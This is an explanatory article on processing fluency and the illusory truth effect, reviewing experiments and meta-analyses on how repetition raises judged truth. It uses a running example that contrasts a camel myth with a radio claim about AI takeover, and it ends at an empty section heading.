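# Processing fluency, familiarity and how people judge claims plausible

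## How people judge claims they cannot check

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, read, recall or understand something. Psychologists study it partly because people treat that ease as a sign of truth. They tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read or when they have seen or heard it before, and a story seems likelier to them when they can easily explain how it would come about. Research on repeated statements began in 1977, mostly with trivia, and has since spread to advertisements, rumours, headlines and political opinions. The findings matter most for claims that people cannot check on the spot, which make up much of what they hear in a day.

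Suppose a woman hears two claims in one afternoon. A friend tells her that a camel's hump stores water, and she nods. Later, somebody on the radio says that AI could take over, meaning that AI systems could gain lasting control over humanity against human wishes, and she laughs. She reacts to each claim in about a second, without checking it. The hump actually stores fat, and *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh's review of how people sort true claims from false ones, lists the water claim among the things most people wrongly believe. No encyclopedia entry settles the claim about AI.

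### What a first reaction can draw on

She judges partly from what she already knows. She knows that camels live in deserts and go a long time without drinking, which fits the water story, and she can't think of a fact that contradicts it. About AI, she may know that chatbots make silly mistakes and that engineers can switch computers off, facts that are relevant to the claim but don't settle it.

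She can also consider the source. A zoologist ought to count for more than a cereal packet on camels, and an AI researcher for more than a film trailer on AI. But people often remember a claim and forget where they heard it, and the woman almost certainly could not say who first told her about the hump.

People can also judge a claim by the argument for it. "A desert animal needs a water tank" is a bad reason to believe that camels store water in their humps. The case for AI takeover has several steps that someone could examine and dispute, but a listener who judges the claim within a second of hearing it has heard none of them.

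Last comes the feeling of processing the claim. The sentence about the camel slid past, and the sentence about AI snagged.

People tend to accept claims by default, which is sensible because most of what they hear in ordinary life is true. Brashier and Marsh find a mild form of this tendency in their own data. When people rate unfamiliar, ambiguous claims on a six-point scale from false to true, the average rating is about 0.3 points to the "true" side of the midpoint. People therefore accept a mundane claim unless something about it gives them a reason to object.

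Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that the feeling of fluency affects the other criteria people use to judge a claim, rather than being a separate criterion weighed against them. On this account, people judge a claim by asking some of five questions: whether other people believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is much evidence for it, and whether its source is credible. They can answer each question by analysis, which means surveying opinion, searching memory, reading the studies or looking up the speaker's record, or they can rely on the feeling. For example, they may infer that many people hold a claim because it sounds familiar, or that there is plenty of support for it because examples come to mind quickly.

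These shortcuts rest on theories that are roughly correct, since material is easier to process when a person has met it before or when it agrees with what she knows. But they can mislead, because ease has many other causes. A page can be hard to follow because the argument is incoherent, the light is poor, or the reader slept badly, and the difficulty feels much the same in each case. Schwarz writes that people notice the feeling but are poor at noticing where it came from.

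Psychologists call this kind of stand-in a cue, meaning something a person can observe and use to judge something she cannot, as a doctor uses a fever to judge whether a patient has an infection. The woman, who cannot observe whether humps hold water, notices without trying that the sentence was easy to take in.

Perceptual fluency depends on things like the contrast of the print or the speaker's accent, while conceptual fluency depends on how complicated the message is and how much the hearer already knows about the subject. Familiarity is the sense of having met a thing before, with or without remembering where. Fluency and familiarity usually go together, because meeting something once makes it easier to process the next time. But a name on the tip of the tongue feels familiar even though it is hard to retrieve. A new item that is very easy to make out can also feel familiar, and for this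 reason people sometimes "recognise" things they have never seen.

Researchers disagree about whether people judge a claim first by what they know or by how it feels. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* sets out the usual account, using the example of the claim that the liquid metal inside a thermometer is magnesium. In this account, people first search memory for related thoughts and images, mainly ones that would confirm the claim, and rely on a feeling if they find nothing useful. Schwarz describes evidence for something closer to the reverse, in which people consult what they know only once a claim has started to feel wrong. If the second account is right, knowledge protects people much less than one would expect, because they never check a false claim that feels right against what they know.

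Either way, the woman's nod and her laugh are both intuitive answers, the first to come to mind. Deliberation is slower, more effortful thinking that may then confirm or replace an intuitive answer. Popular accounts call intuition System 1 and deliberation System 2. An intuitive answer often comes with a sense that it is correct, called the feeling of rightness, which considerably affects whether any deliberation follows.

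### True, plausible and probable

The woman might defend her laugh by saying "that's false", "that's implausible" or "that's unlikely". These are different judgments, though they sound like stronger and weaker versions of the same one.

Judged truth is how true a person says a claim is, whether or not it is true. It differs from liking. Brashier and Marsh observe that a person who accepts that Barack Obama was the first black president of the United States may or may not like him. Unlike an attitude, a judgment of truth usually has a right answer.

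Plausibility is how well a claim or scenario seems to fit what a person already knows about how things happen. *A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) illustrates this with two one-line stories. In one, a balloon lands on a pin and bursts; in the other, it melts. Readers know from experience that pins puncture balloons. To explain the melting, they have to invent a cause, perhaps a red-hot pin, so the second story seems less plausible even though it is possible.

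Definitions of plausibility vary. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, reviewed 22 works on the subject and found writers who tie plausibility to logical consistency, the credibility of sources, simplicity, or the ease of recalling similar cases. They themselves define it as a judgment of whether it makes sense that an event could have happened as it did. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, call it a judgment of potential truthfulness, and stress that a person who finds an explanation plausible accepts it only provisionally, until a better one appears.

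Plausibility is a different sort of quantity from probability. Lombardi and colleagues give the example of Oklahoma, where earthquakes became more frequent. A person may find it plausible that wastewater injection from fracking caused the increase, and also plausible that the movement of tectonic plates did. But if exactly one of these explanations is right and she gives the first a probability of 0.8, she has to give the second 0.2. Claims can be ranked by plausibility, but the ranks have no fixed distance between them, so "twice as plausible" has no clear meaning, while "twice as probable" does. In several studies by Lombardi and co-workers, people who rated competing explanations of climate change from 1 to 10 often scored two of them as highly plausible. The researchers concede that participants may have mixed some probability and belief into their ratings, but people thinking strictly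 in probabilities would not have answered that way.

Added detail can make a claim seem more plausible while making it less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank possible findings by probability. On average, the students ranked "He killed one of his employees" below the same sentence with a motive added, that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive makes a better story, but the longer sentence cannot be more probable, because every case that fits it also fits the shorter one.

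Both differences matter for the listener who laughs at the radio. If she finds AI takeover implausible, she is reporting that it fits badly with how she thinks things happen. She has not said whether she would put its chance at one in ten or one in a million, and her first reaction would be a poor guide to which. The bare claim "AI could take over" includes no mechanism, like the example of the balloon that melts. Adding a vivid mechanism may make the claim feel much more plausible, even though the more detailed claim is strictly less probable.

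### How researchers measure judged truth

In the standard experiment, participants read or hear a set of statements, usually trivia, and later judge the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. If they rate the old statements as truer on average, this is the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a claim to be truer because they have met it before.

Participants usually judge a claim by choosing "true" or "false", marking a point on a short rating scale, or moving a slider along a 100-point line. A rating scale catches small shifts that a true-or-false answer would miss. A scale with an even number of points, such as six, has no neutral midpoint, so people have to lean one way. True-or-false answers let researchers separate a person's readiness to say "true" from her ability to tell true claims from false ones. For example, if she accepts 7 of 10 true statements and 5 of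 10 false ones, and after a change in the experiment accepts 9 of the true and 7 of the false, she has become readier to say "true" but hardly any better at telling true statements from false ones.

The response format seems to matter little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results on repetition from 182 studies. The average effect was 0.36 for the 269 results from rating scales and 0.43 for the 91 from true-or-false choices. Sliders gave 0.23, but from only six results, which is too few to rely on.

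Those figures are effect sizes, which researchers write as d or g. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. (The g version includes a small correction for studies with few participants.) The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical rating falls from the average. If people rate repeated claims at 4.2 on a six-point scale and new claims at 3.8, the difference is 0.4 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the effect size is 0.4. If people disagree more widely and the standard deviation is 2 points, the effect size is only 0.2. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. For example, a difference of 8 points on a 100-point slider with a standard deviation of 20 also gives an effect size of 0.4.

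If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated claim will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new claim only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect size also doesn't measure what people ended up believing. A rise from 1.5 to 1.9 on the six-point scale can have the same effect size as a rise from 3.3 to 3.7, but people still reject the claim after the first rise, while the second moves the average past the middle of the scale.

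Many older papers never reported the spread, which makes their results hard to combine. Partly for this reason, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) abandoned their plan to calculate an overall effect in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. An earlier team had estimated the missing spread in 23 of its 51 studies from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues objected that the spread depends on the scale and on the number and kind of statements, so a figure from one study may not suit another. Ye and colleagues still calculated an overall effect, estimating the missing spread for 136 of their results. They then repeated the calculation with the smallest and largest values they thought reasonable. The overall effect of repetition was 0.37, and it ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values used. This range is narrow enough to establish that repetition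 has an effect, but the second decimal place is not reliable.

Trivia suits these experiments because researchers can look up the answers, about camels for example, and check whether the claims that felt right to participants were true. Nobody can look up whether AI will take over, so the woman with the radio cannot check whether her laugh was justified this way. She can only ask how far to trust such reactions in general, and when the feeling that a claim is right or absurd is evidence about the claim rather than just a result of what she has heard before.

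## How repetition raises judged truth

In 1977 the psychologists Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to judge how true each of a list of plausible statements was, in three sessions held two weeks apart. The second and third sessions mixed some of the earlier statements with new ones. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives as examples the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false statement that the capybara, a rodent, is the largest marsupial. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives two more examples. One, which the researchers counted as true, was that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness is jailed with him. The other, which is false, was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies.

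People rated the repeated statements as truer at each session than at the one before, even though nothing in the experiment had given them a reason to change their minds. Ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

### The standard experiment

Later researchers mostly reduced the design to two stages. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran an unusually careful version. They had 77 British people rate 240 trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). To get statements that people could not settle from memory, they kept the 64 true and 64 false ones with average ratings closest to the middle of the scale. These included the statements that the area between the eyebrows is called the "glabella" (true) and that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years (false).

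In the exposure stage, a new group of people read 64 of these statements one at a time and sorted each into a topic, such as geography or sport. The sorting made them read every statement without raising the question of whether it was true. In the test stage, immediately afterward, they rated the truth of 16 old statements, which they had just read, and 16 new ones. The researchers rotated the statements so that each was old for some people and new for others. Otherwise, the old set might have contained the more believable statements. People rated the old statements 4.80 on average and the new ones 4.12.

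Most experiments look much like this one but with less preparation. *An overview of TED*, which summarizes a database of raw results from 56 studies, shows how little their procedures vary. In 89% of the procedures, exactly half of the test statements were repeated from the exposure phase. Three quarters of the tests were on the same day as the exposure, and the average gap in those was under four minutes.

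### Measuring the rise within items or between items

The 1977 design allows two comparisons. The within-items measure tracks the same statement over time, for example by subtracting the capybara statement's rating in the first session from its rating in the third. The between-items measure compares the ratings of old and new statements in the third session.

The within-items measure requires people to rate a statement's truth when they first encounter it, and those who remember their rating may repeat it just to be consistent. With the between-items measure, people can do something else during the exposure stage, such as sorting the statements by topic.

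In 2010 Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke published the first meta-analysis of the effect, pooling 51 studies from before 2008 and giving more weight to the more precise ones. The effect size was 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items (given as 0.53 in some later papers). The gap was widest when the second rating came on the same day as the first. Within items, the same-day effect was only about 0.25, against about 0.45 after longer gaps, as one would expect if people were remembering and repeating their own answers.

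### How large the effect is

The current estimate, 0.37, comes from Ye and colleagues, who analyzed 182 studies that appeared from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. They excluded within-items results and experiments in which people encountered a statement more than once before the test. Their estimate should therefore be compared with the 0.50 from 2010. Its closeness to the within-items estimate of 0.39 is a coincidence.

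The newer and larger collection averaged 0.57 before an adjustment for small studies lowered it to 0.37, according to the *Supplementary Information* by Ye, Attali and colleagues. The drop from 0.50 to 0.37 therefore does not mean that newer studies find a smaller effect.

Small studies give noisier results than large ones, so some overshoot the true effect and others undershoot it. If the overshoots reach print and the undershoots stay in a drawer, the small studies that anyone can find will show larger effects than the big ones, and the average will come out too high. Ye and colleagues found this lopsided pattern. To correct for it they used a method with the acronym PEESE, which fits an equation to all the results:

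effect = a + b × (standard error)²

The standard error is roughly how far a study's result would stray from the true value by chance, and it shrinks as the study grows. So the corrected estimate is *a*, the effect that the equation predicts for a study so large that it has no chance error.

A reviewer suggested the correction. The *Peer Review File*, which *Nature Communications* published with the paper, shows that the first draft covered 108 studies and made no such adjustment. Ye and colleagues had argued that correction methods do not work with a model like theirs, which allows for several results from one study. The statistical reviewer disagreed and warned that the uncorrected figure was probably inflated. The same reviewer questioned how the team had calculated individual effect sizes. Their formula requires the correlation between people's ratings of old and new statements, which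 none of the papers reported. An alternative formula that doesn't require it gave 0.64 before correction instead of 0.57. Ye and colleagues kept their own formula but conceded that its narrower margin of error might be too narrow.

The corrected figure of 0.37 is uncertain. PEESE becomes less accurate when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do, and Ye and colleagues ask readers to treat the figure with caution. Small studies can also show larger effects for reasons other than unreported results, such as a stronger manipulation. Still, there is good reason to suspect that disappointing results went unreported. In their earlier review, Henderson and colleagues found that 124 of the 129 studies that reported an overall test had found the effect. Without selective reporting, a success rate that high would require each study to have about a 96% chance of detecting the effect, and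 psychology studies typically have less than 50%.

There is little doubt that repetition raises judged truth. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a registered report, found a clear effect. The journal had accepted the plan before anyone collected data, so it would have published a null result too.

Effect sizes from individual papers are hard to compare because similar rises in ratings can give different effect sizes, depending on the calculation. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, ratings rose by 0.68 points. Dividing that by the spread of single ratings, about 1.45 points, gives an effect size of roughly 0.47. In one of Hassan and Barber's experiments, ratings rose by 0.73 points on a six-point scale, but they reported an effect size of 1.00 because they divided by how much the rise varied from person to person, which is a smaller number.

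### What makes it larger or smaller

Chance differences between samples account for only about 15% of the variation among the 366 results. The rest comes from real differences between experiments, or from differences in how people's ratings were spread. At face value, the estimates imply that the true effect varies across experimental conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect of 0.37. If the true effects followed a bell curve around that average, repetition would leave judged truth unchanged or lower it in about one condition in five.

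Some of that spread arises because several experiments told people which statements were false. The table gives the average corrected effect for the features that mattered most in Ye and colleagues' analysis.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect (g) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| *What people did when they first met a statement* | | |
| Judged its truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| Did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
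| Only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| *Kind of statement* | | |
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| *Sign of truth or falsity at first meeting* | | |
| A sign that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| No sign | 0.43 | 287 |
| A sign that it was true | 0.70 | 33 |

Repetition had hardly any effect on how true a statement later seemed if people had judged its truth when they first saw it. Ye and colleagues found that the effect reversed slightly when people learned at first exposure that a statement was false: on average, they later rated it as less true than a new statement.

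The small effect for headlines matters because worries about repeated misinformation are mostly about news. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect may be small because researchers often don't choose headlines that people are unsure about, and because readers may be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. However, the uncertainty range for headlines is 0.01 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to zero or close to the overall average.

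The effect of repetition did not differ reliably between true and false statements, between statements people read and those they heard, or between online and laboratory studies. Paraphrased statements gained at least as much in judged truth as those repeated word for word, though this is based on only 16 results.

In nearly all experiments, each person rates a mixture of old and new statements. Reviewers pointed to earlier evidence that the effect shrinks when one group rates only old statements and another only new ones, perhaps because an old statement stands out as easy only beside harder ones. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs, but this is weak evidence because they had only five results from separate groups. Those five averaged 0.17, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.28 to 0.61.

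Another reviewer objected more broadly to comparing studies that differ in many ways at once. In the draft, Ye and colleagues had concluded that conditions matter when people first see a statement but not when they are tested on it, partly because the time people had to read a statement at the test made no difference. But that comparison combined tests given minutes after exposure with tests given a month after. The published paper states the conclusion more cautiously and adds that the data are too limited to show how the study features work in combination. Together, the features explain about 37% of the variation between studies.

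### How many repetitions

The experiments in Ye and colleagues' collection used a single earlier exposure, but outside the laboratory people may hear a claim dozens of times. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions. Their first experiment showed 51 American adults 50 trivia statements in random order, repeating each statement so that it appeared one, three, five, seven or nine times in total. Participants rated how interesting they found the statement each time. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a six-point scale. The second experiment, with 57 younger adults, used up to 27 showings, so the session took more than an hour. All the statements were true, so that nobody would leave with a false belief.

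| Times shown in the first session | Experiment 1: average truth rating | Experiment 2: average truth rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Judged truth rose most at the second encounter, when people who had seen a statement once saw it again at the test. In the second experiment, that one earlier showing added 0.62 points, and the next 26 showings together added 0.61. Beyond nine showings, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

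Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which would mean that each doubling of the number of showings adds about the same amount to truth ratings. A logarithm does fit their data better than a straight line, but ratings level off faster than a logarithm predicts. Under their formula, going from no showings to 27 should raise ratings nearly five times as much as going from none to one, but it raised them only twice as much. There may therefore be a ceiling, at least for trivia that people read on a screen for an hour, probably without much interest by the end.

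The few earlier studies with more than three repetitions disagree. Arkes and colleagues had people rate statements in six sessions. They found that judged truth rose clearly at the second session but not reliably after it, and concluded that further repetition has no effect. Hassan and Barber's numbers are similar, but they interpret them as gains too small for a study of that size to detect. DiFonzo and colleagues embedded rumours in a story and found that belief rose through as many as nine repetitions, by less each time.

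Repetition can also backfire when people notice it and suspect a motive. Koch and Zerback put the statement that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations into a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, either one, three, five or seven times. Repetition increased belief in the statement, but readers also saw the repetition as an attempt to persuade them. This made them trust the speaker less, which lowered their belief. People may not resist a claim in this way if they hear it from several people who seem to have nothing to gain, although the experiment did not test that.

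The woman who nodded at the claim about the camel's hump has probably heard it many times since childhood. The curve suggests that most of the increase in how true it seems to her came from the early hearings.

### How long it lasts

In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues found no sign that the effect of repetition fades over time. The between-items effect was 0.48 when the test came on the same day, 0.43 when it came within a week and 0.48 when it came later. But almost all of that comparison was between different studies, which may also have differed in their statements, tasks and participants.

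Henderson, Simons and Barr avoided that problem by testing the same people four times: immediately, then a day, a week and a month later. Each time, participants rated 16 statements they had read at the start but not yet rated, along with 16 new ones. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom finished all four rounds.

| Time since reading | Old statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
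| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

More than 40% of the rise in judged truth had gone after a day, and about a fifth was left after a month. The remaining effect was still statistically clear but small, at 0.14 of a point on a seven-point scale. Ratings of new statements barely moved, so the effect shrank because ratings of the repeated statements fell.

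Experiments disagree about how delay changes the effect of repetition on judged truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a smaller effect after a week than after a few minutes, while Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes and a moderate one after a week. The results may differ because of what people did when they first saw the statements. Ye and colleagues note that judging truth at that point suppresses the effect for only about two days. In the studies they collected, the average effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but no steady decline remained once they adjusted for other features of the studies.

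Hassan and Barber's results also show that the effect of repetition does not always fade at the same rate. One week after a single showing, their statements still had an advantage of 0.51 and 0.62 points in the two experiments, about twice what Henderson, Simons and Barr found after the same delay on a slightly shorter scale. Part of the difference may come from the first task, in which Hassan and Barber asked people how interesting each statement was. Henderson and colleagues suggest in their review that such a question implies the statement is true. Heavy repetition can more than make up for a week of forgetting. After nine showings, the advantage a week later was around a full point, larger than a single reading produced in *The Trajectory of Truth* even when the test followed immediately.

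### Who shows it

Most people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, 85% of participants gave repeated statements higher average truth ratings over the whole study. The share was lower in any single session, falling from 75% in the first to 61% after a month. Some of the other participants may be immune to the effect, but each session had only 16 repeated and 16 new statements, so chance differences between the statements could easily hide a small effect in one person's ratings.

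The size of the rise differs a good deal from person to person. The TED analysis puts all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and on that scale repetition adds 0.08 on average. The standard deviation of the rise is 0.10 between people, 0.07 between experiments and only 0.03 between statements. In other words, who is judging matters more than which trivia statement they are judging. (The same page reports an average effect size of 0.70, but it presents this as an illustration. It comes only from studies that shared their raw data, with no correction for small studies.)

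Researchers have had little success identifying who is more susceptible to the effect. De keersmaecker and colleagues found that it held across differences in cognitive ability, desire for definite answers and thinking style. Henderson, Simons and Barr found no overall link with age between 18 and 65, though their model suggested that 50-year-olds show a larger effect than 25-year-olds immediately and a smaller one after a month. Hassan and Barber did find a larger effect in older participants, in a sample of 51 people.

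Measurement may be part of the problem. *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* argues that conflicting results come largely from scores too unreliable to support a correlation. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no measurement error. If a perfectly reliable intelligence test correlates at 0.4 with true susceptibility to repetition, but the susceptibility score has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 0.2, which a study with 50 or 100 people will often miss. The failure to find a link with intelligence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligent people are as susceptible as everyone else.

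### Where researchers have looked

Few experiments resemble how people encounter claims in daily life. Henderson and colleagues' systematic map, which catalogues research without estimating the effect, covers 181 studies. Of these, 116 took place in a laboratory or classroom, 48 online and only two in participants' homes. In most studies, participants were exposed to the claims and judged their truth in the same session.

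The studies also cover a narrow range of people and materials. Every published study had a first author working in one of 12 Western countries, and nearly half of these first authors were in the United States. More than half of the studies used students. Three quarters used trivia, and 85% showed each statement once before the test. Only 4% repeated a statement's meaning in different words, which is how most claims are repeated in conversation. In 6% of the tests, more than a month had passed since the exposure. In a search five years later, Ye and colleagues found one article from Asia and one from South America.

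Studies use nearly the same materials but many different methods. The map lists 55 tasks, or combinations of tasks, that people performed while first reading the statements, and 19 ways of recording their truth judgments. With that much choice, a researcher can unintentionally settle on a version that produces the effect.

Only 8% of the studies checked whether participants already knew the answers, and very few used statements that people cared about. Henderson, Simons and Barr say their results may not carry over to topics on which people hold strong prior beliefs. Their participants probably had no such beliefs about subjects like the glabella.

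## Why a repeated claim seems truer

Psychologists disagree about why people rate a statement as truer when they encounter it again. The four main explanations differ in what people remember, what they feel and how this leads them to judge the statement true. More than one could apply to the same person.

### Four explanations

The oldest explanations rely on memory for the claim. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino suggested in 1977 that people treat how often they have met a statement as a sign of its truth. In the simpler recognition account, one earlier encounter is enough. A listener hears that a camel's hump stores water, recognises the claim and credits it to some source, perhaps a teacher. The claim now looks better supported because the teacher and the present speaker seem to agree. If this account is right, the effect depends on whether she believes she has met the claim before. A new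 claim that she mistakes for an old one should seem truer, and repetition should not make an old claim seem truer if she takes it for new.

In the source-forgetting account, a person remembers a claim but forgets where she got it. She would normally discount something she had read on a cereal packet, but she can't do that once she has forgotten the source, and she may take the claim for something she has always known. If this account is right, people should distrust a claim from a bad source for as long as they remember the source, and begin to believe it as that memory fades.

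On the fluency account, reading a sentence makes it easier to read and understand the next time, and readers take that ease as a sign of truth, even if they don't remember the first reading. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, compare the feeling to the sense of depth that two converging lines give on a flat page. The lines still seem to recede after viewers remind themselves that the page is flat, though they don't have to act on the impression. If the account is right, anything that makes a statement easier to process should make it seem truer, even to people who don't recognise it.

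Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed that people judge a claim by how much its parts refer to in memory and how coherently those references are linked. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, illustrate this with the statement that Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. Reading it activates what a person remembers about the Red Baron, the war and the links between them. Someone who has never heard of him creates a new memory entry and links it to the war. At the second reading, these links already exist, so the statement has more references in memory, more coherently linked, and the reader is more likely to call it true. The statement is also easier to process, but in this account the ease is a by-product of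 the links. Claims that share parts with an earlier claim should therefore also seem somewhat truer, as long as the parts fit together in the same way.

### Testing the role of recognition

People tend to give higher truth ratings to statements they think they have seen before. In a 1979 study, the psychologist Bacon included statements that contradicted ones people had read earlier. People rated a contradiction as relatively true when they mistook it for a repeat, and as relatively false when they noticed the change. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025), in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*, found that the link between recognition and judged truth also differs depending on whether people remember a statement or are guessing when they say they have seen it.

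A claim can seem truer when people only believe they have seen it before. In *Truth by repetition… without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach told people that certain statements had appeared before, and this alone raised the statements' judged truth. Nobody had read those statements earlier, so ease from an earlier reading cannot explain the result. People seem to believe that a claim deserves some credit if it has appeared before.

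A claim can seem truer when repeated even if nobody has asserted it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, first showed some people largely unknown claims as questions, much as someone might ask whether camels store water in their humps. This reduced the later rise in judged truth but did not eliminate it. The result is awkward for the recognition account, since someone who asks a question isn't vouching for the claim. But people may remember what the question was about and forget that it was a question.

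### Claims from a known liar

A repeated statement from a trustworthy source could seem truer because the person remembers the source or because the statement is familiar. In 1992 the psychologists Begg, Anas and Farinacci separated these explanations by attributing each statement to one of two kinds of speaker and telling people that one kind gave true statements and the other false ones. Someone who remembers that a liar made a statement should reject it, but familiarity should make it seem truer. So if people rate a liar's statements as truer than new ones, they must be relying on familiarity.

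Over four experiments, people rated liars' statements as truer than new ones, except when the sources were especially memorable. Begg and colleagues also estimated how much familiarity and remembering the source each contributed. When they made it harder for people to control their answers, remembering the source had less influence, but the influence of familiarity did not change.

Henkel and Mattson (2011) found a similar result in *Reading is believing*. Repetition made statements seem truer at several delays, whether their source was reliable or unreliable. It made no difference whether people learned that a source was unreliable before or after reading. The effect occurred when people remembered little about the statements or who had made them, which fits source forgetting.

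In an older experiment, Brown and Nix found the shift from disbelief to belief that source forgetting predicts. They told people which statements were false. A week later, people rated the repeated false statements as less true than new false ones. When the wait was a month, people rated the repeated ones as truer, apparently because they had forgotten the correction faster than the claim.

People also forget that they have only just learned something. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports four experiments with 773 people that used the standard two-stage procedure, except that participants said whether they had known each trivia statement before the experiment instead of judging whether it was true. They claimed more prior knowledge of the statements they had just seen.

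### Separating recollection from ease

Begg and colleagues' logic can be written as a probability tree. Psychologists call models of this kind multinomial processing trees. The modeller assumes that each answer comes at the end of a hidden path, gives every fork in the path a probability, and then finds the probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave. For a statement that a liar made, a small tree looks like this:

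```
Statement from the lying source
├─ r      remembers who said it            → "false"
└─ 1 − r  does not remember
   ├─ f      it feels easy to process      → "true"
   └─ 1 − f  it does not feel easy
      ├─ g      guesses                    → "true"
      └─ 1 − g  guesses                    → "false"
```

To get the chance of an answer, multiply along each path that leads to it and add the paths together:

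P("true" | lying source) = (1 − r) × [f + (1 − f) × g]

For a truthful source only the top branch changes, because remembering the speaker now leads to "true". That adds r to the formula:

P("true" | truthful source) = r + (1 − r) × [f + (1 − f) × g]

If new statements get no help from ease or recollection, people can only guess, and the chance of "true" is g.

As an invented example, suppose people say "true" to 70% of the truthful speaker's statements, 50% of the liar's and 40% of the new ones. The first two formulas differ only by r, so r is 0.20. People therefore forget the speaker 80% of the time, and dividing 0.50 by 0.80 gives a 0.625 chance that they say "true" when they have forgotten. Since g is 0.40, f has to be 0.375. People believe the liar's statements more often than new ones, although they remember the liar and reject the statement one time in five. If they remembered half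 the time, with f and g unchanged, they would say "true" to only 31% of the liar's statements, fewer than for new ones, which is why memorable sources removed the effect.

A tree with three unknowns and three observed percentages will nearly always fit, so a good fit doesn't test the model. For a real test, researchers need more types of statement than unknowns. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, built a fuller tree. Besides recollection, guessing and the ease that comes from repetition, it had branches for knowing the answer and for the extra ease that true statements may have without repetition. They concluded that repetition makes a statement easier to process whether or not people want it to, but that people can change how they interpret that ease.

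Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues later reused the instructions that Unkelbach and Stahl had devised to show this. German students read 60 statements and, 15 minutes later, judged 120, half of which they had already read. Before judging, some students were told that all the earlier statements were true, others were told that all were false, and a control group was told nothing about them. The table gives the results for neutral trivia, averaged over true and false statements.

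| What students learned about the old statements | Said "true" to old | Said "true" to new |
|---|---|---|
| All were true | 81% | 30% |
| Nothing | 74% | 39% |
| All were false | 17% | 58% |

Students who had learned nothing behaved almost as if they knew that the old statements were true. When students learned that the old statements were false, the effect strongly reversed. This looks like the opposite of what Begg and colleagues found, but these students had an easier task. They only had to notice that a statement was old, which most people can do after 15 minutes, whereas Begg's participants had to remember which speaker had made it. The control group also took an average of 2.7 seconds to answer old statements and 3.6 seconds to answer new ones, which is direct evidence that repetition made the old statements easier to process.

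Warning people about the effect can make repetition less persuasive. Calio (2019), in *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, a dissertation on whether the effect is stable and avoidable, reports an experiment with 167 people. Half of them read an explanation of the effect and a request to resist it, with a prize of 30 euros for each of the ten most accurate. The warning cut the effect size from 0.57 to 0.27. In a tree model with branches for ease, knowledge and guessing, the warning lowered only the probability that people relied on how easily they processed a claim. The model fit the data well, with 8 estimated probabilities for 16 observed percentages.

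However, a good fit does not show that people were relying on a feeling. The "fluency" branch in Calio's tree exists only for repeated statements, so it captures anything that makes people say "true" to them more often, after accounting for knowledge and guessing. Coherent links in memory would raise the branch's estimated probability as readily as a feeling of ease. The same answers can also support different descriptions of the effect itself. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, varied the share of true statements at the test in three experiments. Their results mostly suggested that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. But when they allowed knowledge of true and false statements to differ in the model, they could also describe the effect as a greater readiness to say "true".

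### Repeating only part of a claim, or its opposite

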